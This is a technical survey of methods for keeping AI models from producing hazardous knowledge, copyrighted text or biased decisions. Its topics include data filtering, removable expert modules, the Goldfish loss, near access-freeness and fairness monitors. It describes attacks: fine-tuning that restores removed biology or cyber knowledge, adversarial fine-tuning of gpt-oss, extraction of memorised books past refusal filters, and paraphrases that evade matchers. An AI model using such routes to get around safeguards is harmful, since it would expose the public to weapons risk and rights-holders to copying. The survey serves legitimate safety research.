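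Removing tokens also made refusals easier to teach. After a short round of refusal training, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model with documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeds because it only has to detect unfamiliar words. That model was much worse at distinguishing one medical field from another.

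They also warn that the trend may reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that the filter missed, or from search results.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Any filter will miss some documents. Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues developed, tries to limit the harm they do. During training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The team reserved a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject and controlled which text could adjust them:

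- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject adjusts only the reserved parameters.
- Text confidently labelled as something else passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text adjusts the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the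 unlabelled amount.

Gradient masking was also used to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore the model's performance on biology, compared with 50 after RMU. Recovery took 325 steps when only biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 350 when medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out too. Gradient masking matched the stricter filter's resistance to fine-tuning while retaining more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects, but it made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6% less efficient.

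A later method gives each dual-use subject its own switch. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, worked at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The output of a layer's modules is

*h*_out = *m*₁E₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂E₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N E_N(*h*_in)

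where *h*_in is the layer's input and each E is a module. E₁ is the large core module for general knowledge, which is always on. The other values of *m* are switches that the provider sets to 1 or 0. In the main experiment, virology papers always adjusted the virology module and adjusted the core only half the time, so most of what the model learned about virology ended up in the part that the provider can switch off.

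One training run can produce a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 possible combinations. A provider could turn virology on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate model for each combination. Switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, at every model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

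The modules did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues found that an ordinary model would need 85% of its normal training to match the filtered model on the subjects it was meant not to know, and 60% to match the modular one. Even 60% is far from ignorance, although general language skill probably accounts for much of that figure at this scale.

Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, and they expect an attacker with much more data to succeed at least partly. They also don't know how refusal training and other post-training would affect the modules. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

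Gradient masking and switchable modules both require pretraining from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The researchers add new experts, train the model further to move the hazardous knowledge into them, and delete these experts before release. On Qwen3.5, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 32.4%, which rose to only 42.8% after the 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. On Intern-S2, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

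These rebound figures show that a developer can safely continue to improve a model, but they don't directly measure tamper resistance. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the new experts still attached, so that the experts would absorb any hazardous knowledge, and then removed them. A developer can do that before release, but somebody who downloads the finished model doesn't have those experts.

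### Pushing the model away from a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their models false biology, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering out documents. They had Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the rewritten papers often raised their scores.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success using gradient ascent during pretraining. The same technique ruined Qwen3.5 when Jin and colleagues applied it to the finished model. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the data and, after every 50 normal training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The normal steps repaired most of the damage to other subjects, although biology suffered somewhat.

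They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues had run a similar test for biology, and the two sets of results differ greatly:

| Test | After unlearning | After filtering | With the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million | 92 million (gradient masking) |
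| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion parameters | 0.15 million tokens | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression in pretraining) |

With suppression, recovering the knowledge took two million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still only a shelf of books. Glarou and Jaggi also tested token filtering, after which recovery took 0.23 million tokens, only about twice as many as with document filtering.

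In this test, 100,000 tokens undid filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million, but the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and some of the improvement on that measure probably comes from learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specific questions. They also used a larger model with far more pretraining. A figure for tamper resistance therefore means little without the model, the attacker's data and the definition of recovery.

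### Wei and O'Brien on whether filtering is worth it

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering chemical and biological weapons knowledge out of training data. Wei granted that filtering has an advantage other approaches lack, because nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model really knew nothing dangerous.

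Wei objected that Anthropic could not make filtering effective enough without removing too much useful knowledge. Removing only information directly about weapons had a fairly small effect. Removing more gave mixed results, and Wei expected that a filter broad enough to work would take out so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering data related to that ability too, but the results did not give Anthropic enough assurance. Classifiers, by contrast, are easy to update when a new jailbreak or threat appears.

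Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but asked for the evidence behind it. O'Brien wanted to know whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how careful the filter was, and whether the company had tested the models with textbook questions or realistic tasks. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from neighbouring subjects. In O'Brien's project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology had prevented most of the loss in knowledge of ordinary biology.

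Some of the published evidence supports Wei. A cut of 2.9 percentage points is small, and a filtered model could use information from abstracts supplied with the questions. But Wei's claim about the harm to science is harder to assess, because Anthropic has not published the experiments with broader filters. O'Brien and colleagues brought WMDP scores close to chance without a notable loss in college-level biology. However, their model was far weaker than Claude, and they used multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about professional research.

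O'Brien also questioned whether everyone needs the same model, since perhaps more than 99% of users would be content with one that lacked advanced virology. A developer could pretrain one filtered model, continue training a copy on the deleted documents, and offer that copy only to registered scientists. The switchable modules that Roland and colleagues published later are a cheaper way to do the same thing. Either approach would greatly reduce the harm that filtering does to science, but neither would stop a model from using dangerous text that it finds with a search tool.

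Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it first appears, because they focus on different kinds of models. Wei was writing about hosted models, for which Anthropic can run classifiers, and did not rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses. O'Brien accepted that the costs and benefits of filtering are debatable for hosted models and focused mainly on open ones, where the developer can't rely on a classifier. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post makes the same point about refusal training and input filters.

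### What a release changes

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still ask people not to misuse it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face and found that the documentation for only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy. Such a policy may not be legally binding, and the developer often has no practical way to find out who is breaking it.

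A developer therefore needs to know before release what a determined person could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had already filtered their pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge, reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, according to the documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

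*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI then attacked the larger model itself. The company used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and also trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

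This is a more relevant test than asking an unmodified model to refuse, because it covers attackers who remove the refusals. Including a browser also covers the main weakness of filtering. But somebody with better data or a better training method could get further than the test did. The test also does not show how much difference the filter made, since OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss. A company can repeat the test when new methods appear, but it could not withdraw the released weights after a bad result.

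Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, also rely on filtering. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

Hacking may be harder to filter than virology. Someone who defends a computer network has to understand how attackers break in, and much of the skill involved in hacking is ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

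Jin and colleagues also tested their removable experts on cybersecurity, which offers some indirect evidence. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by less than two points. The side effects were larger on Gemma 4, whose score on school-level maths problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%, although ordinary fine-tuning later restored most of the loss. The cybersecurity questions were multiple-choice, and a model that fails them might still find a flaw in a program by reasoning about the code.

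## Copyright: blocking copied output and preventing memorisation

Generative AI can involve copying a novel in three ways. A developer copies it into a training dataset, training may store so much of the text in the weights that the model is itself a copy, and the model may reproduce pages of the novel for a user. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, treat these as separate legal questions, since a court could excuse the training and still object to the model or its output. A runtime control acts only once the model is in use, so it can prevent just the third kind of copying.

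### Matching output against an index

The most direct control compares what a model writes with a collection of existing works. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, has such a control. According to GitHub's *Code referencing*, the software compares a suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. Fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Programmers can choose to block matching suggestions or to see them with the original file and any detected licence. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search so that it doesn't delay the programmer.

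Showing the licence is a sensible alternative to blocking, because programmers may reuse much public code if they follow the licence conditions. But the control can detect only code in its index, which excludes private repositories and code published elsewhere. To protect novels in the same way, a chatbot provider would have to obtain the books and index them.

A matcher can also work while the model is writing. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a control that checks each new token before adding it to the answer. If the token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that also appears in the training data, the model has to choose a different one. If only finished answers were checked, a model might be so confident of a memorised passage that it produced it on every attempt.

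Searching the whole training set at every token would be too slow, so the team used a Bloom filter, a compact table that detects every stored run of tokens but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a table of all ten-token runs took up 40.5 gigabytes. The team reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only runs that occurred more than once, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. If the run length is too short, the control blocks common phrases, and if it is too long, memorised snippets get through.

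### What a matcher misses and what it wrongly blocks

Suppose a novel contains this (invented) sentence:

> The lighthouse keeper counted eleven ships before breakfast, and by noon the sea had taken back every one of them but the smallest.

A model that has memorised the novel writes:

> The lighthouse keeper counted 11 ships before breakfast, and by midday the sea had taken back all of them but the smallest.

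Any reader would call this a copy, since 19 of its 22 words appear in the original in the same order. But the three changes leave no run of more than five identical words, so a control that blocks runs of ten would let it through.

Ippolito and colleagues found that models make such changes without being asked. When the control blocked the exact wording, the models added spelling mistakes, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and". Copilot's filter at the time also failed when the programmer's own code used French variable names, because the model then produced a memorised function with French names. Counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the team's estimate of memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text.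 The model could reproduce 1.42% of passages exactly and 2.57% nearly exactly.

A provider could loosen the matching rule to catch close copies, but this would block more lawful writing, and even exact matching blocks some. A student may quote two sentences of a novel to discuss them. A parody has to echo its target, and *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that US courts have accepted even word-for-word copying in some parodies. A publisher may have licensed the text to the service, or a novelist may paste in a chapter of their own to have its spelling corrected. In all these cases the matcher correctly reports a match, but it has no information about who owns the text, who has permission to use it or why the user wants it.

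The provider can fix some of this by leaving works out of the index once their copyright has expired, ignoring text that the user supplied, and allowing quotations up to a certain length. A length limit protects novels better than short works, though. A 50-word limit would prevent anyone from reading a novel through the chatbot but would allow a whole haiku or the chorus of a song.

### How much of a book a model stores

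The more a model has memorised, the more often a matcher has to intervene. Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. This test is demanding because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%), and models rarely assign such high probabilities throughout a text they haven't memorised.

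Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of *Beloved*, but under 2% of most of the books. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. These figures are minimums, since a more thorough version of the test raised the result for *Beloved* to nearly 80%.

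Averages don't show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the 200 came. A company could quote that average in court while a novelist quoted the figure for Harry Potter, and both would be accurate. Any claim that a model has or hasn't memorised a work therefore needs a measurement for that work and that model.

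Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. They found no memorised passages apart from standard copyright notices and popular quotations, so chance can't explain the other results.

Hosted models have refusal training and filters that might prevent copying, but these safeguards were unreliable in 2025. When Ahmed and colleagues tested four hosted models, they recovered between 4% and 96% of one Harry Potter book, depending on the model. In most of their experiments with other books, they recovered 10% or less.

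*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted matches of five words, such as "two cups on the table", which a competent writer might produce by chance. It also pooled matches from generated text about 100 times as long as the book, and its prompts included detailed summaries that could have given away some of the wording. It did not test books that the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

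Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding that the models reproduced some passages of several hundred words, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much memorised text. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in or considering lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure as evidence.

### Choosing and cleaning the training data

A developer can avoid many copyright problems by training only on works that are out of copyright or that come with permission. For example, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, has offered AI companies a paid licence since September 2024. There is also plenty of openly licensed text. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, TinyComma, on 169.5 billion tokens of it. However, they report that models trained only on such text perform worse, partly because copyrighted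 writing tends to be higher quality.

A model may reproduce parts of a copyrighted book even if it was never trained on the whole text. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues found that it had memorised famous quotations from one of the books they tested. It had probably learned them from websites that quoted the book.

A less restrictive approach is to use public web pages but respect owners' objections. Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, was trained this way. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers read each website's robots.txt file, where an owner can tell automated crawlers to stay away. If an owner has objected this year, they also drop copies of the site's pages from earlier years. They exclude paywalled material and material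 whose licence forbids commercial use.

The amount of material removed depends heavily on how developers treat websites that have expressed no preference. For one large collection of web pages with images, dropping only the sites that had objected removed about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites listed in a database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Opt-outs also miss some material. Some datasets record where an image file is stored but not the page it appeared on, so developers cannot check the page owner's wishes. An author's robots.txt file also has no effect on a pirated copy on someone else's site.

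Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, has a more direct effect on memorisation. Models are much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times. If a novel appears on 20 websites, a developer can keep one copy and delete the other 19. Ippolito and colleagues point out that the model may still memorise the remaining copy. Complete deduplication is also hard, because reviews, study guides and fan sites quote the same passages in otherwise different documents. Cooper and colleagues found that models from several companies had memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online.

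### The Goldfish loss

A training-time measure can reduce memorisation of the text that remains. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves some tokens out of this calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the positions t in G

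Here x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and G is the set of positions that count towards the loss. In ordinary training, G contains every position. Suppose the developer leaves the position of "eleven" out of G in the sentence about the lighthouse keeper. The model still receives "eleven" as input when it predicts "ships", but it is never trained to predict "eleven" after "counted". When it later generates the sentence, it has to guess the number.

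The longer the passage, the less likely the model is to reproduce it exactly. If training leaves out one token in 50, a 500-token page has ten gaps. If the model has a 30% chance of predicting each missing token, it will get all ten right about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). The gaps must fall in the same places whenever the passage appears, or the model would learn the missing tokens from another copy. Hans and colleagues therefore choose each gap by a fixed rule applied to the tokens just before it.

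Apertus 1.5 combines the Goldfish loss with the data filtering described above. Xu and colleagues kept the settings of the previous version and extended the method to the tokens that represent images and sound. This approach suits an open-weight model because the protection is in the weights.

The Goldfish loss targets exact copying, so, like a matcher, it may not stop near-copies. A model that outputs "twelve" instead of "eleven" may still reproduce the rest of the page, and a page with ten wrong words is still recognisably a copy. The developer also has to choose the method before training.

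Tamper resistance matters less for copyright than for weapons knowledge, because anyone who fine-tunes an open model on a novel until it recites the text already has the novel. A more realistic concern is that fine-tuning on other material can bring out text the model memorised earlier, and the best protection against that is to prevent memorisation.

### Near access-freeness

None of these measures gives a limit on how likely a model is to copy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one. In many countries, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every output y,

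p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, and safe(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. The number k is a limit, measured in bits, on how much more likely an output can become because the model had access to the work. The same inequality holds for the total probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to the work, so it covers paraphrases as well as exact copies.

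Suppose the safe model would produce a particular paragraph by coincidence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and k is 20. The real model then produces it with probability at most

2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

At a billion requests a day, the average wait for one copy would be more than three trillion years. But if the safe model would produce a short phrase with probability 2⁻²⁰, the limit is 2²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1, which gives no protection. That may be acceptable, since copyright rarely covers short phrases. The limit also gives no protection when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

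One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and to train a model on each half. For any output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that each of the two models has memorised one poem and recites it half the time:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After rescaling |
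|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A, in the first half only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B, in the second half only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never copies, even though both of the models it combines copy constantly. Rescaling doubled the remaining probabilities, so k is 1. If poem A had been in both halves of the training data, both models might have recited it, and in that case the combined model would have too. The guarantee therefore depends on thorough deduplication.

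Calculating the smaller probability for every possible output is impractical for a large language model. Vyas and colleagues also describe a runtime version. An ordinary model drafts an answer, and the system rejects it and tries again if the ordinary model was more than 2ᵏ times as likely to write it as at least one of the half-data models. If the system accepts half of the drafts, the guarantee weakens by only one bit.

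He and colleagues developed a more practical runtime method called Anchored Decoding. It pairs a large model with a small one trained on openly licensed text, such as TinyComma, and blends their predictions for each token. The system has a limited budget for departing from the small model's predictions. When the two models' predictions are similar, it uses little of the budget, which leaves more for later tokens. When the large model suddenly assigns a very high probability to a word that is unlikely under the small one, it may be reproducing memorised text, and the budget limits how far the system can follow it. The budget starts smaller if the large model seems to have memorised the prompt, such as the opening of a famous novel.

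Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the small one on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels, with little loss of fluency or factual accuracy. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, it took about 1.1 times as long to run. However, the main version gives a weaker guarantee than the inequality above, because it limits the average departure over all possible answers, and a rare answer could exceed that limit.

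### Objections to a mathematical guarantee

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy its training data. The limit applies to each response separately, so small amounts of information can add up across responses. For example, a model could answer each request with the next 20 binary digits of a stored poem. A safe model that tossed coins would produce any particular 20 digits with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the limit holds with k = 20. If the poem takes up 4,000 digits, a user can rebuild it from 200 answers, none of which contains a recognisable word. Nobody would build such a model, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings.

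Cohen also shows that the split-data method can fail on a single prompt. In Cohen's construction, a user who describes only the ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect, gets the full text back. This is possible because the method's value of k can vary between prompts and is sometimes too large to be meaningful.

The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that the comparison with a safe model is legally wrong, because someone who copies a book can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Other critics argue that copyright is too complicated to reduce to a limit on information, and several doubt that anyone can deduplicate web data well enough. The definition also doesn't restrict what the weights store. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could store its entire training set and still satisfy the definition, provided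 the outputs were different enough.

Cohen proposes a different standard, based on the "clean room" that companies use to make compatible products without copying. If a user would almost never produce something similar to a particular book with a model trained without that book or anything derived from it, the same user should also be very unlikely to do so with the real model. The standard covers a whole series of prompts, and it protects careful users but does not guarantee that the model will stop those who are trying to copy.

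Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single document has much influence on the model. It can meet Cohen's standard if at most one training document derives from each copyrighted work. But the guarantee weakens as the number of copyrighted works grows, so Cohen considers the result mainly theoretical. Noisy training also tends to produce worse models.

### Whether a model contains copies

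Courts have disagreed about whether storing a work in a model's weights counts as copying it. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court decided GEMA's case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the lyrics were in the models behind ChatGPT and could be reproduced from them, and it held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. German law allows copying for text and data analysis, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court did not extend this exception to memorised lyrics or to the chatbot's answers.

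The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics (reasoning summarised in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). Cooper and colleagues similarly think the case against a developer is weaker when someone has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy.

The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter could stop the chatbot from reproducing the lyrics, but they would still be in the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a company may need a combination of filters, licences and retraining.

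A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London reached a different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The judge held that a model is not an "infringing copy" of the photographs it was trained on if it doesn't store or reproduce them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts concerned, so a runtime control had dealt with that part of the dispute. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

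GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, a US company whose service generates songs. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training, storing them in the model, offering the model to the public and generating similar songs. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered and incomplete form. Neither Munich ruling is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report from the music site laut.de, noted that OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the time of the Suno ruling.

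The conflict between the Suno ruling and the Getty judgment may be narrower than the direct contradiction described in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The London judge started from the finding that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs, whereas the Munich judges had evidence that lyrics and songs could be extracted. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that either finding could be correct, depending on the model and the work. The two rulings also fit Lemley and Cooper's prediction that courts will treat a model as a copy only where the work is easy to extract.

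The answer matters most to developers of open-weight models, because every download could then count as distributing a copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than hosted ones, but they warn that copyright law may do so.

### Pirated libraries and the European code

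US courts have so far concentrated on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, and that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was too. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them as a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025.

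Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users, and that the authors did not claim to have received any infringing output. An output filter can therefore help a developer defend its training, even though it doesn't undo any copying. It could not help with the pirated library, because Anthropic had infringed by how it obtained and kept the books. Similarly, the Munich court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed download restrictions to take them from YouTube. Buying or licensing the works would have dealt with the objection to how they were obtained in both cases.

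Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, a different judge in the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, largely because the authors had not produced good evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. According to Ahmed and colleagues, neither group of authors had shown that the models could output substantial copies of their work. Cooper and colleagues found that no model they tested had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. Authors whose books a model has largely memorised would have a stronger case. A class action requires members to have broadly the same complaint, so this variation between books also makes it hard for authors to sue over memorisation as a group.

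The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, covers both data collection and model outputs. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree not to bypass paywalls or other technical protections when collecting data, to exclude websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to respect robots.txt files. They also agree to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models can state this prohibition in the documentation.

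The code doesn't specify which safeguards to use or how well they must work. A hosted provider could cite an output matcher and report how many exact and near copies it misses. The developer of an open model also promises technical safeguards, but it can't rely on a filter that users may delete. It would have to cite deduplication, the Goldfish loss or careful licensing, and measure what the released weights can still reproduce.

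## Harmful bias: measuring and correcting patterns across many outputs

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model turns down one woman because she has never used a certain accounting package and another because her covering letter is vague. A recruiter who reads the rejections finds nothing wrong with them. At the end of the year, the company discovers that the model advanced 10% of the men to an interview but only 8% of the women.

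A filter can catch a slur in a rejection letter by reading that letter alone. Unequal treatment is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs, so finding it requires comparing decisions. Before deployment, a tester can do this by changing one detail of an application and running the model again. Once the system is in use, a monitor can count the decisions real applicants receive.

### The same résumé under two names

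Economists have long tested employers by sending out pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 language models. They gave each model real US job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with names typical of either Black or White Americans, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call each candidate.

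Only pairs in which the two names receive different answers affect the gap. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted the White-sounding name and rejected the Black-sounding one in 953, and did the opposite in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black-sounding names instead, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women.

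Gao and colleagues think that post-training probably caused the reversal, though they didn't test this directly. They also point out that a preference for Black applicants is no fairer than the old preference for White ones. A company that assumes its model shares the familiar bias of human employers might therefore correct in the wrong direction.

Paired tests are easy to run and isolate the effect of a name, but they cover only the prompts that the tester thought of. They also can't show what happens to real applicants, who differ in more than their names.

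### Estimating a gap while the system runs

A runtime monitor keeps a running count of decisions for each group and estimates the gap between the groups. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors of this kind that need no access to the model's workings. Their example is a bank that lends to people from two ethnic groups. Demographic parity compares the groups' chances of getting a loan. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who would repay. The two measures can give different results, and a company has to choose one before it starts counting.

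For demographic parity, a simple monitor needs four numbers: how many people from each group have applied and how many the system has accepted. If the acceptance rates so far are p_A and p_B, among n_A and n_B applicants, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, rates of 10% for men and 8% for women give a gap of 2 percentage points, plus or minus 2.5. The true gap could be anywhere from 0.5 points in women's favour to 4.5 points in men's favour, so the company can't yet rule out chance.

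To work out how many cases it needs, the company has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

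With rates of 10% and 8%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or 3,200 people in each group. A company that receives 50 applications a month from each group would need more than five years of data. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, half the gap would require roughly four times as many people.

If only one applicant in ten belongs to the group with the lower rate, the company needs about 16,400 applicants in total, compared with 6,400 when the groups are the same size. Small employers will therefore learn more from paired tests, or from pooling their results with those of other customers of the same software.

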